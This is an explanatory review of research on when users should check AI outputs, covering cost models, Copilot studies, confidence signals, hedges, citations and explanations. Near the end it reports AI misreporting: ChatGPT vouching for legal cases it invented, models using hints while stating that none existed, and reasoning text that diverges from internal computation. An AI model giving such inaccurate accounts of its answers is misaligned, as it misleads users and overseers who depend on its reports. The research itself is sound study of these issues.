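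The recordings also show why simple measurements can underestimate the time programmers spend checking. Programmers often accepted a suggestion before they had properly checked it, either to see it with the editor's colour coding or to find out what Copilot would suggest next. The average checking time for these suggestions was about three seconds counting only the time before acceptance, and 15 seconds including checks afterwards. Programmers later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

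A click on "accept" may therefore mean that the user is satisfied, or only that they want a closer look. Software that records the click as the final decision will make c look too small and the output too good.

### Deciding whether to show a suggestion

Even a bad suggestion takes time to read. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore calculate whether a programmer using Copilot would finish sooner without seeing a given suggestion. They compare the time it takes to write the code unaided with the time it takes to verify the suggestion and then either accept and edit it or reject it and write the code.

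Showing the suggestion is worthwhile only if the probability of acceptance is above

(verification time + waiting time) / (writing time after rejection − editing time after acceptance)

For example, suppose a suggestion appears instantly, and a programmer needs five seconds to verify it, 15 seconds to edit it or 40 seconds to write the code by hand. Accepting the suggestion would save 25 seconds, before counting the time to verify it, so Copilot should show it if the programmer has at least a 20% chance of accepting it.

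These times are hard to estimate. The researchers' best model for predicting verification time from the code and the suggestion explained only 13% of the variation, hardly better than assuming the median every time. They were much better at predicting whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, so they based their method on that alone.

They tested the method on records from 535 programmers, who had accepted roughly a fifth of the suggestions they saw. The method could have hidden about a quarter of all suggestions, and the programmers had rejected nearly 95% of those. This suggests that Copilot could have interrupted them less often with unhelpful suggestions. But because the test used past data, it couldn't show whether the programmers would have finished sooner. Some of the rejected suggestions might also have given them useful ideas.

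The programmer's activity also made a large difference to whether they accepted a suggestion. Using data from the 21 programmers in the earlier study, the researchers predicted acceptance with 62% accuracy from Copilot's records alone, and with 84% accuracy when they added the programmers' own labels for their activity. Someone planning the next function may ignore a suggestion they would have accepted a minute later. The effort of checking therefore depends on the user's state of mind as well as on the output.

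Acceptance can also be a misleading target. Mozannar and colleagues trained a program to predict acceptance, then used it to choose between shorter and longer pieces of correct solutions to 164 programming problems. When the prompt already contained some of the code, the program gave its highest score to a piece from the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. The start of a solution is easy to accept but leaves most of the code unwritten. A tool that maximised acceptance might offer many small suggestions that take more time to check than they save.

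The programmers in these studies used the 2022 version of Copilot, which suggested anything from a single line to a whole function or class. Their times are a poor guide to current coding agents, which may return hundreds of lines at once. Users still have reason to review the agents' work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees.

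### Cheaper models and the cost of human time

The price of generating an output has fallen much faster than the price of an hour of human attention. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

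*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the Epoch AI report, gives the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the $0.0004 figure from Epoch AI's work.

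If the badge maker's time is worth $30 an hour, the three-minute check costs $1.50. That is 83% of the combined cost if the formula costs 30 cents to generate, and more than 99.9% if it costs $0.0004. At the lower price, making the model free would save only $0.0004, while shortening the check by a tenth would save 15 cents.

When the price of an output falls but the time needed to check it doesn't, checking becomes a larger share of the total cost. That share will vary, because a long agent session may still use several dollars' worth of computing.

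Users pay to generate a formula whether they accept it as is or check it first, so the price doesn't affect which of those is better. It does affect whether using the system is better than doing the work by hand. Falling prices should therefore lead people to give AI systems more work, without giving them a reason to check less of it. But if they have no more time for checking than before, they may accept more outputs unchecked because there are more of them.

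### When users don't know the probabilities

The formulas depend on p, and users rarely have a good estimate of it. Ten correct outputs in a row are weak evidence that a system is right more than 90% of the time, because a system that is right exactly 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of producing such a run. Users who accept everything unchecked may not know about the failures. Checking also teaches users how often the system errs, so it can be worth more than the formulas suggest.

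A rough estimate of p is good enough for low-stakes work, but it can waste a lot of time when the stakes are high. If the true p is 0.9 and the badge maker believes it is 0.95, they will accept the formula when they should have checked it, and lose one minute on average. If an error would waste ten hours and they believe p is 0.995, the same mistake loses them about 44 minutes. Reliable confidence signals would be most valuable for high-stakes work.

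Bansal and colleagues warn that their own policy of accepting confident recommendations could be dangerous in practice. A system that has been right in the past may fail in unexpected ways when circumstances change, and users may not revise their estimate of how likely it is to be right.

The effort of checking and the effort of fixing a missed error are also hard to compare because people feel them instead of calculating them. Comparing rows means three tedious minutes now, while the hour of reprinting is only a possibility and may fall to a colleague. A user who ignores the colleague's hour is in effect using a smaller L. Skipping the check may then be in the user's own interest, even though the organisation that employs them both would be better off if it were done.

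Choosing an action takes effort too. In the badge example, the right choice between accepting and checking saves one minute, so someone who spends two minutes deciding loses more time than they could save. In Blackwell's model, this thinking uses attention, and the simulated user keeps gathering evidence and reconsidering only as long as that seems more worthwhile than acting.

### Doing the best that a limited mind can do

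Despite these difficulties, the cost model may still be useful as an account of real users if it is combined with computational rationality. In this theory, people choose the best behaviour available to them within the limits set by human cognition, the design of the device and the environment. *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) brings together work that uses the theory to explain how people adapt to computers.

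Rational users in this sense can be ignorant and make mistakes. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, call it a misconception that a rational user must know everything. People may not know their options, and some prefer a quick reward to a larger one later.

The theory changes what counts as the best choice. Suppose that half of a user's formulas are for scratch work, where an error wastes 15 minutes, and half are for payroll, where it wastes ten hours. The other numbers are the same as in the badge example. Working out the best action might take two minutes per formula, bringing the average total to about 10.7 minutes, including time lost to errors. The rule "check payroll, accept the rest" leads to the same actions without those two minutes, so the average is about 8.7 minutes. Checking everything averages about 10 minutes, which is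 also less than working out the best action each time. A user who follows a simple rule may therefore be making better use of their time than one who calculates what to do for every formula.

A user can make the best choice available and still get a bad result. Someone who has seen only correct formulas so far, and has no quick way to find the faulty rows, may sensibly accept a wrong formula. Telling them to be more careful wouldn't make checking faster, but a tool that listed the blank results might, because it would change the constraints on their choice.

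Computational rationality faces the same objection as the decision-support view, because a theorist could explain any behaviour after the fact by proposing a suitable limit. To avoid this, researchers need to measure the limits separately. They could time how quickly each person compares rows, count how many planted errors that person misses, and ask how likely they think a new formula is to be right. They could then use the theory to predict who should check in a later task where everyone knows how serious an error would be. If people chose differently, the researchers couldn't explain the mismatch by adjusting c, d or p, because they would already have measured them.

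## Confidence signals and sources as evidence that an output is right

The badge maker checks every formula because nothing on the screen helps them tell which ones are faulty. A confidence signal might help, but only if it separates right formulas from wrong ones well enough to change what the badge maker does next.

### What a signal is worth

Suppose the system attaches a flag to each formula. It marks 80% of formulas as high confidence, and 97% of those are right. It marks the other 20% as low confidence, and 62% of those are right. Overall, 90% of formulas are still right, and the other numbers in the badge example stay the same. The average times in minutes are now:

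| | Accept unchecked | Check, then repair if necessary | Do by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence (p = 0.97) | **1.8** | 3.6 | 20 |
| Low confidence (p = 0.62) | 22.8 | **10.6** | 20 |

The user should accept the high-confidence formulas and check the rest, for an average of

0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 10.6 = **3.56 minutes**

Without the flag, checking everything takes an average of five minutes per formula, so the flag saves 1.44 minutes per formula. If reading the flag took longer than that, the user would do better to ignore it.

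The whole saving comes from the high-confidence formulas, because the user would have checked the others anyway. The user now misses an error in 3.9% of formulas, up from 2%, but skips four out of five checks. A designer who counted only missed errors would conclude that the flag had made things worse.

The same flag saves more time when a missed error would waste more. If a missed error wastes ten hours, the user should check the high-confidence formulas and do the low-confidence ones by hand. This cuts the average time per formula from 15.8 minutes to about 9.5.

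A flag can also be informative without changing what the user does. Suppose formulas marked "high" are right 92% of the time and those marked "low" are right 82% of the time, in the same proportions as before. With an hour at stake, accepting is the best choice only when p is above 92.5%. Both rates are below that, so the user checks every formula, as they would without the flag.

A confidence flag that marks less reliable outputs as more reliable is worse than no flag. If the system in the first example swapped its two labels and the user trusted them, the user would accept the least reliable fifth of the formulas and check the rest. The average time would rise to 7.4 minutes.

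### Calibration and discrimination

A well-calibrated signal may still be useless. If 90% of a system's formulas are right and it marks every formula "90% sure", its calibration is perfect, but the badge maker has no reason to treat any formula differently from the others. The label lacks discrimination, which is how well a signal separates right outputs from wrong ones.

Conversely, a signal can discriminate perfectly between right and wrong outputs and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a system marks every right formula "60% sure" and every wrong one "50% sure". A user who had worked out the pattern could accept every "60%" formula and do the "50%" ones by hand, at an average of two minutes each. A user who took the percentages literally would check everything and gain nothing from the signal.

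*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures calibration and discrimination separately. For calibration, it sorts answers into bands by confidence and finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. It averages these gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. For discrimination, it uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal no better than guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect signal has an AUC of 1.

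The flag in the first example has an AUC of about 0.81, counting ties as half. A weaker flag that labeled 80% of right formulas and 60% of wrong ones "high" would have an AUC of 0.6. Formulas it labeled "high" would be right 92.3% of the time, just short of the 92.5% threshold, so the flag would be worth nothing to the badge maker, though another flag with the same AUC might be worth a few seconds.

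### What different signals measure

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty into three families: the probabilities of the words it generates, its own reports of how certain it is, and the consistency of its answers when it responds several times. An interface can show any of these estimates for a whole output or highlight particular passages. It can also cite sources, so that the user can check the output against something outside the model.

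| Signal | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to produce each word or piece of a word, given the text so far | They are low wherever several wordings would do, and can be high for a mistake |
| Stated confidence, in numbers or words | The model's own report of how likely it is to be right | The report may be much the same for right and wrong answers, or the reader may misjudge the phrase |
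| Disagreement between repeated samples | How much the answer changes when the model tries again | The model may make the same mistake every time |
| Highlighted passages | Whatever score the designer chose, for each part of the output | Users may ignore too many highlights, or overlook errors outside them |
| Cited sources | Whether there is outside evidence for a claim | The source may not exist or may not support the claim, and the user may not open it |

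Token probabilities can mislead users about whether a spreadsheet formula is right. If two functions can both extract the first letter of a name, a model might give each a probability of 50%, even though either would work. If the model nearly always assumes that people have a middle name, it may give a probability close to 100% to the part of the formula that fails for people without one.

Repeated samples could show the user which rows to check. The system could write the initials formula five times, run all five versions and list the rows where the results differ. At current prices, this adds very little cost. But if all five versions require a middle name, they will give the same wrong result for names without one.

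These measures may also fail to detect that the model misunderstood the user's intent. A model that divides a column of monthly sales by 12 may do so with high probability, report high confidence and give the same answer every time. Its confidence may be justified for the question it answered, even though p for this user's intent is close to zero.

### How well current models report their own confidence

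Researchers have found that the quality of stated confidence varies widely between models and tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 models on 200 questions, using a score that depends on both calibration and discrimination. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Two models scored better than the human tester. Several others were reasonably accurate but scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its confidence accordingly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, although it consistently understated its confidence.

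Some models express nearly the same confidence in every answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that in a test with buried evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. About 81% of those 118 answers were right, compared with about 79% of all 123, so its high confidence barely helped users decide which answers to check. Fable 5's stated confidence varied more. Across models from six labs, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%.

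Confidence signals were much better in other tests. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) describes a difficult task in which models had to name the author of a text and say how sure they were. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1%, and its average confidence was 43% although it was right only 5% of the time. A user could reasonably take a name seriously if either of the first two models gave it with 80% confidence, but not if DeepSeek did.

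Models also have some ability to predict which unsolved problems they can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave each one a probability of success, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The probabilities distinguished successes from failures with an AUC of 0.714, even though the model had already excluded the problems it rated least promising.

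A model's reported confidence can be a better signal after it attempts a question than before. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the two. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUC rose from 0.50, no better than chance, before the attempt to 0.79 afterwards. The gains were modest for factual recall. A tool that asks a model how confident it is may therefore get a more useful answer by asking after the attempt.

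For some tasks, stated confidence is misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging a writer's age. Several treated the style of a passage as a sign of who had written it. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong, so sending low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have worked no better than choosing answers at random, and for three models it would have worked worse. This is one unusual task, but it shows why designers need to test a signal on the work their users do.

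### What people think models know

A model's internal confidence helps users only if it is conveyed to them. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people read three older models' answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with the model's explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities but did not show it to the participants. The models' confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60, which in the badge example could be too low to be useful.

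In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their average AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer that the model gave a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Making a model's language match its confidence would therefore probably give users a better idea of p.

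The warning did not improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most of them knew little about the subjects, and when they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had learned which outputs to doubt but had no better answers to replace them with. Someone with a textbook or a knowledgeable colleague might have benefited from the same warning.

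### Expressions of doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges change what people do when they can look for other evidence. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, while the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. One of these three groups saw no hedges, and the other two saw hedges on half the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") and the other in a general form ("It's not clear, but…").

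| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. People shown these hedges also searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers, compared with 23% of the unhedged ones. The hedges therefore changed what people did next, as proponents of the decision-support view would hope.

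But the researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge was no evidence of whether an answer was right. Hedges may have helped mainly because the system was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra caution worthwhile. The system's low accuracy also explains why people did best without AI. If 90% of its answers had been right and people had otherwise behaved the same way, those who saw unhedged answers would have been right about 83% of the time, compared with about 77% for those without AI.

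Hedges also lead people to reject right answers. General hedges raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% on questions the system got wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% on questions it got right. By these figures, a general hedge increases overall accuracy only if more than about 43% of the answers that carry it are wrong. First-person hedges had a smaller downside. Still, a system that hedges every answer could easily do more harm than good, especially if most of its answers are right.

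The exact wording of a confidence statement also affects whether people rely on an answer. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% beginning "I'm pretty confident it's". A model may produce one of the last two phrases rather than the other for no particular reason, but the difference could determine whether the user checks the answer.

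Explaining an AI system's uncertainty may have little effect on how confident users are in their decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the system was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. An explanation of the system's uncertainty had no significant effect.

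### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A single confidence score for a long output doesn't show users which parts to check. Highlighting specific parts might make a check faster (a lower c in the cost model) or more likely to find an error (a higher d), depending on what the highlights mark.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the code that people were most likely to edit. To find the likely edits, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same solutions, and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

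The tokens highlighted as improbable were often correct. Many were at the start of a new step, where the program could reasonably have continued in several ways. In one task, these highlights missed a wrong function name and a keyword that doesn't exist in Python. In another task, the method that highlights likely edits marked a single character, an extra zero that made every result wrong.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
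|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers were significantly faster when the tokens they were likely to edit were highlighted than when improbable tokens were. The difference in tests passed was not statistically significant in this small study. Programmers also changed more of the likely-edit tokens when these were highlighted, leaving 35% as they were, compared with 54% without highlights. Highlighting improbable tokens had little effect: programmers left 74% of them unchanged with highlights and 77% without. One programmer called these highlights "noise" and ignored them.

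The researchers who tested the likely-edit method already knew how people had corrected the same code. An ordinary tool would have to predict edits to new code, so its highlights would probably be less accurate. Even good highlights can also encourage people to stop too soon. Removing the extra zero made the program pass every test, but it still failed in one unusual case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw the zero highlighted submitted code with this fault. People without that highlight made the mistake about as often, but took longer to submit.

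Villavicencio and colleagues found that more detailed uncertainty information can make people less careful. They asked 192 people eight medical questions and showed them answers from an AI system that was right on four. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on improbable words.

The shading made people agree with the system more often. Scores for the whole answer and scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers but didn't increase agreement. People who saw a score for each step also did fewer internet searches and followed fewer links, perhaps because they felt that somebody had already checked the work. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shading used token probabilities while the other displays used the model's own confidence ratings, so their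 different effects may be due to the type of signal as well as the level of detail.

### Sources and contradictions

A cited source can be better evidence than the model's confidence, because it may be right where the model is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and 12 obscure factual questions. Half of the AI answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

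| Answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement whether or not the answer was right. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

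The best combination depends on how accurate the system is. People made the fewest mistakes with sources alone when the system was wrong, and with sources plus an explanation when it was right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, adding the explanation would reduce mistakes overall once more than about 57% of answers were right. Most current systems would easily exceed that accuracy on questions like these, but people who received a wrong answer would still make more mistakes than with sources alone.

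Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people did open sources, they took about two minutes per question instead of one, and their accuracy on questions the system got wrong was 37%, compared with 24% when they left the sources closed. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even after opening sources, they usually answered incorrectly when the system was wrong, which suggests that users need more than a link to check an answer.

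Sources can affect people who don't open them. Some participants said the presence of links made an answer more credible. When the system was wrong, people who saw sources without an explanation felt more confident in their final answers than people who saw neither, even though they agreed with the system less often. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. If a system cites pages that don't exist or don't support its claims, its links could increase reliance without providing any evidence.

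Interviews in *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) suggest that confident wording can convince users before they check the sources. Of 21 participants who tried AI search engines, 16 raised overconfident language as a problem. One said, "It writes so confidently, I feel convinced without even looking at the source." When this participant opened the source, they found it was bad and began to doubt the answer.

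Readers can detect some errors without checking another source. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked people whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The wrong answer was yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Software that highlighted such contradictions might help the many readers who missed them, but it wouldn't help with explanations that are consistent but false.

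### Deciding when to stop looking for evidence

Someone who opens one source has to decide whether to open another. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, studied this kind of choice in two experiments with 54 people each. Participants compared two options by revealing facts about them one at a time, and could stop whenever they liked. Some had an AI assistant that summarised their own notes, giving either the gist (the main differences between the options) or a verbatim summary that kept the details.

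In the main experiment, each fact cost three points and choosing the better option earned 50. Leaving aside a smaller bonus for identifying the most important facts, another fact was worth buying only if it raised the chance of a correct choice by more than six percentage points.

People chose the better option more often with the assistant. The benefit was greatest when important and trivial facts came in random order, and in that condition gist summaries helped more than verbatim ones. The assistant added no new facts, so it probably helped because people struggled to combine the facts they had already read.

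The summaries did not clearly help people decide when to stop. About 44% of searches with gist summaries ended within the range the researchers had defined as optimal, compared with 42% with verbatim summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with the assistant also revealed about nine more facts than people without it, which lost them about 28 points. Their accuracy was about 18 percentage points higher, which was worth only about nine points. The bonus may have made up some of the difference, but people may still have lost more points by revealing extra facts than they gained from being more accurate.

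## Explanations and tools that make checking easier

A confidence flag helps the badge maker decide which formulas to check. A good explanation or tool can improve the check itself by making it faster (a lower c), more likely to find an error (a higher d), or both.

Suppose a tool lists every row where the formula returned nothing. Reading the list takes half a minute, while looking through a sample of rows takes three, and it reveals 95% of errors instead of 80%. As before, 90% of formulas are right and a fault takes ten minutes to fix. The average times for checking, in minutes per formula, are:

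| | If a missed error wastes one hour | If it wastes ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of rows (c = 3, d = 0.8) | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Faster but no more thorough (c = 0.5, d = 0.8) | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| More thorough but no faster (c = 3, d = 0.95) | 4.25 | 6.95 |
| Faster and more thorough (c = 0.5, d = 0.95) | 1.75 | 4.45 |

The speed of a check matters more than its thoroughness when an hour is at stake, but thoroughness matters more when ten hours are. The tool also makes it worth checking more often. With an hour at stake, a user who samples rows should stop checking once p exceeds 92.5%, but a user with the list should keep checking until p is about 99%.

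### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI system's answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think this matters more than whether the explanation describes how the system really reached its answer.

An explanation can make an AI system's answer easier to check. Suppose a system says whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can trust the system, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the system also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than exploring every dead end. Some famous problems in computer science are similar, in that finding a solution can take an impractically long time but checking a proposed one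 is fast.

An explanation like this can make even an inaccurate system useful. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time. The AI system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always show whether its answer is right. The person can accept the correct answers and sort the other images unaided, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Whether the two-point gain is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to read the explanations, most of which will be for wrong answers.

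The maze also shows how narrow such help can be. If the line crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may exist, so the person still has to look for it. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit isn't enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

The same kind of explanation can be enough to check one answer but not another. A user can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source that says he was born in Ulm. But highlighted praise from the start of a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

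Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and note whether people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 cases, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer, and the combination did no better. In the five cases where the explanation did let them verify it, the combination did better. The combination also did better in the other three cases, but it did so even without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. A stronger test would keep the task the same and change only how easy it is to verify the answer.

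### How effort and rewards changed overreliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

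| What the researchers changed | What happened to overreliance |
|---|---|
| Made the maze larger, without showing a route | It rose between easy mazes (10 × 10 squares) and medium ones (25 × 25) |
| Highlighted the route | It fell in hard mazes (50 × 50), with no clear change in easy or medium ones |
| Wrote the route as directions ("left, up, right…") instead of highlighting it | It was higher in medium and hard mazes |
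| Turned the highlight blue after it crossed a wall | It fell to 0% in hard mazes, though only 15 people saw this version |
| Paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent | It fell in hard mazes |

The cost model can explain why a highlighted route would help only in hard mazes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is wrong one time in five and each wrong answer loses the user 300 seconds, so accepting its suggestion loses 60 seconds on average. An easy maze takes ten seconds to solve, or five to check by tracing a highlighted route, so checking is well worth the effort with or without the route. A hard maze takes 180 seconds to solve, so without a route it is better to accept the suggestion. If a highlighted route takes 20 seconds to trace, checking takes 56 seconds on average, including the time to solve the maze when the route is wrong, so checking becomes slightly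 better than accepting.

The written directions gave the same route as the highlights but took more effort to follow. In an exploratory analysis, people with written directions overrelied on the AI about as much as people with no explanation. Overreliance therefore seems to have depended on how much effort the information took to use, not just on whether people had it.

In the last study, participants could accept less pay to work with a route or earn more by working without one. They gave up a larger share of their pay for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions. This also suggests that they weighed effort against reward.

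These results support the prediction that people check more when checking is easier, although the researchers recorded people's answers, not whether they checked. They had also expected highlights to reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but this did not happen. They suggest that those mazes were not hard enough. That explanation fits the cost model, but it would be more convincing if they had measured the effort beforehand and predicted where the benefit would begin.

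Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because walls are easy to recognise and every wrong suggestion in these studies came with a route that visibly broke the rules. The explanation for a faulty formula may contain no such obvious mistake.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

When an explanation doesn't help people verify an answer, it may persuade them to accept it anyway, as in the trivia experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people and the AI system were about equally accurate. Explanations, even those written by humans, appeared to increase people's agreement with both right and wrong outputs. When the system was wrong, people did worse than they would have alone.

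Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reviews other experiments in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. One likely reason is that participants paid little attention to the explanations. But in some studies, people who did engage with them became overconfident in their decisions, even when the explanations contained no useful information.

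Many of the explanations in these experiments show which features, such as particular words in a review, influenced the system most. These can occasionally expose an error. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations seldom help. The highlighted features often look plausible even when the answer is wrong, so the doctor may miss the error. The system can also reach a correct diagnosis from irrelevant features, which may lead the doctor to reject it. Even a doctor who avoids both mistakes still has to diagnose the patient from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

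### Whether language models can explain their own answers

A user who doubts an output can easily ask the model to explain it. Sarkar argues that the reply doesn't explain how the model produced the output, and proposes calling it an "exoplanation". A mechanismal explanation would draw on facts about the model, such as its training data or internal activations, but an exoplanation does not. According to Sarkar, the model generates it one word at a time, like any other text, and has no access to the computation that led to its answer. Asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt doesn't change this, though it may lead to a better answer.

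Sarkar gives the example of a lawyer who relied on ChatGPT to check cases it had made up. ChatGPT replied that one "is a real case" and that it was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, which sounded like independent evidence. The lawyer's firm later said it had made a "good faith mistake" in not realising that a piece of technology could make up cases. The lawyer could have avoided the mistake by searching either database for the cases, without knowing how ChatGPT worked.

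Sarkar's broader argument depends on the premise that a model has no access to information about how it produced an answer. Researchers have since tested this in several ways, with mixed results.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text reflects what influenced the answer, researchers put a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether models that use the hint mention it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies in which models often used the hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint while stating that the question contained none. Written reasoning can also contain an error that doesn't affect the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) discusses cases in which a model corrected a mistake internally but left it in the text. A user who checked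 each step might then reject a correct answer.

A model may keep writing out reasoning after its answer is settled. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to read two large models' answers from their internal activations while the models were still writing. On easy questions that mainly required recall, they could do this far earlier than a monitor could identify the answer from the text. Stopping the models early on these questions cut the amount of text by up to 80%, with similar accuracy. On difficult multi-step questions, the reasoning looked more genuine, and stopping early saved at most 30%. The models appeared to change their minds almost only in responses where their internal state also shifted considerably. An apparent change of mind may therefore be a useful sign of uncertainty, while a long argument for an easy answer may be no evidence that the model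 considered alternatives.

This fits other evidence that written reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models, although the study tested only one kind of hint.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the strongest case against Sarkar's claim. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, both with and without its explanation. The predicting models made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they had the explanations.

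A model's own explanations also led to better predictions than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks. But about 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five of the predicting models. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

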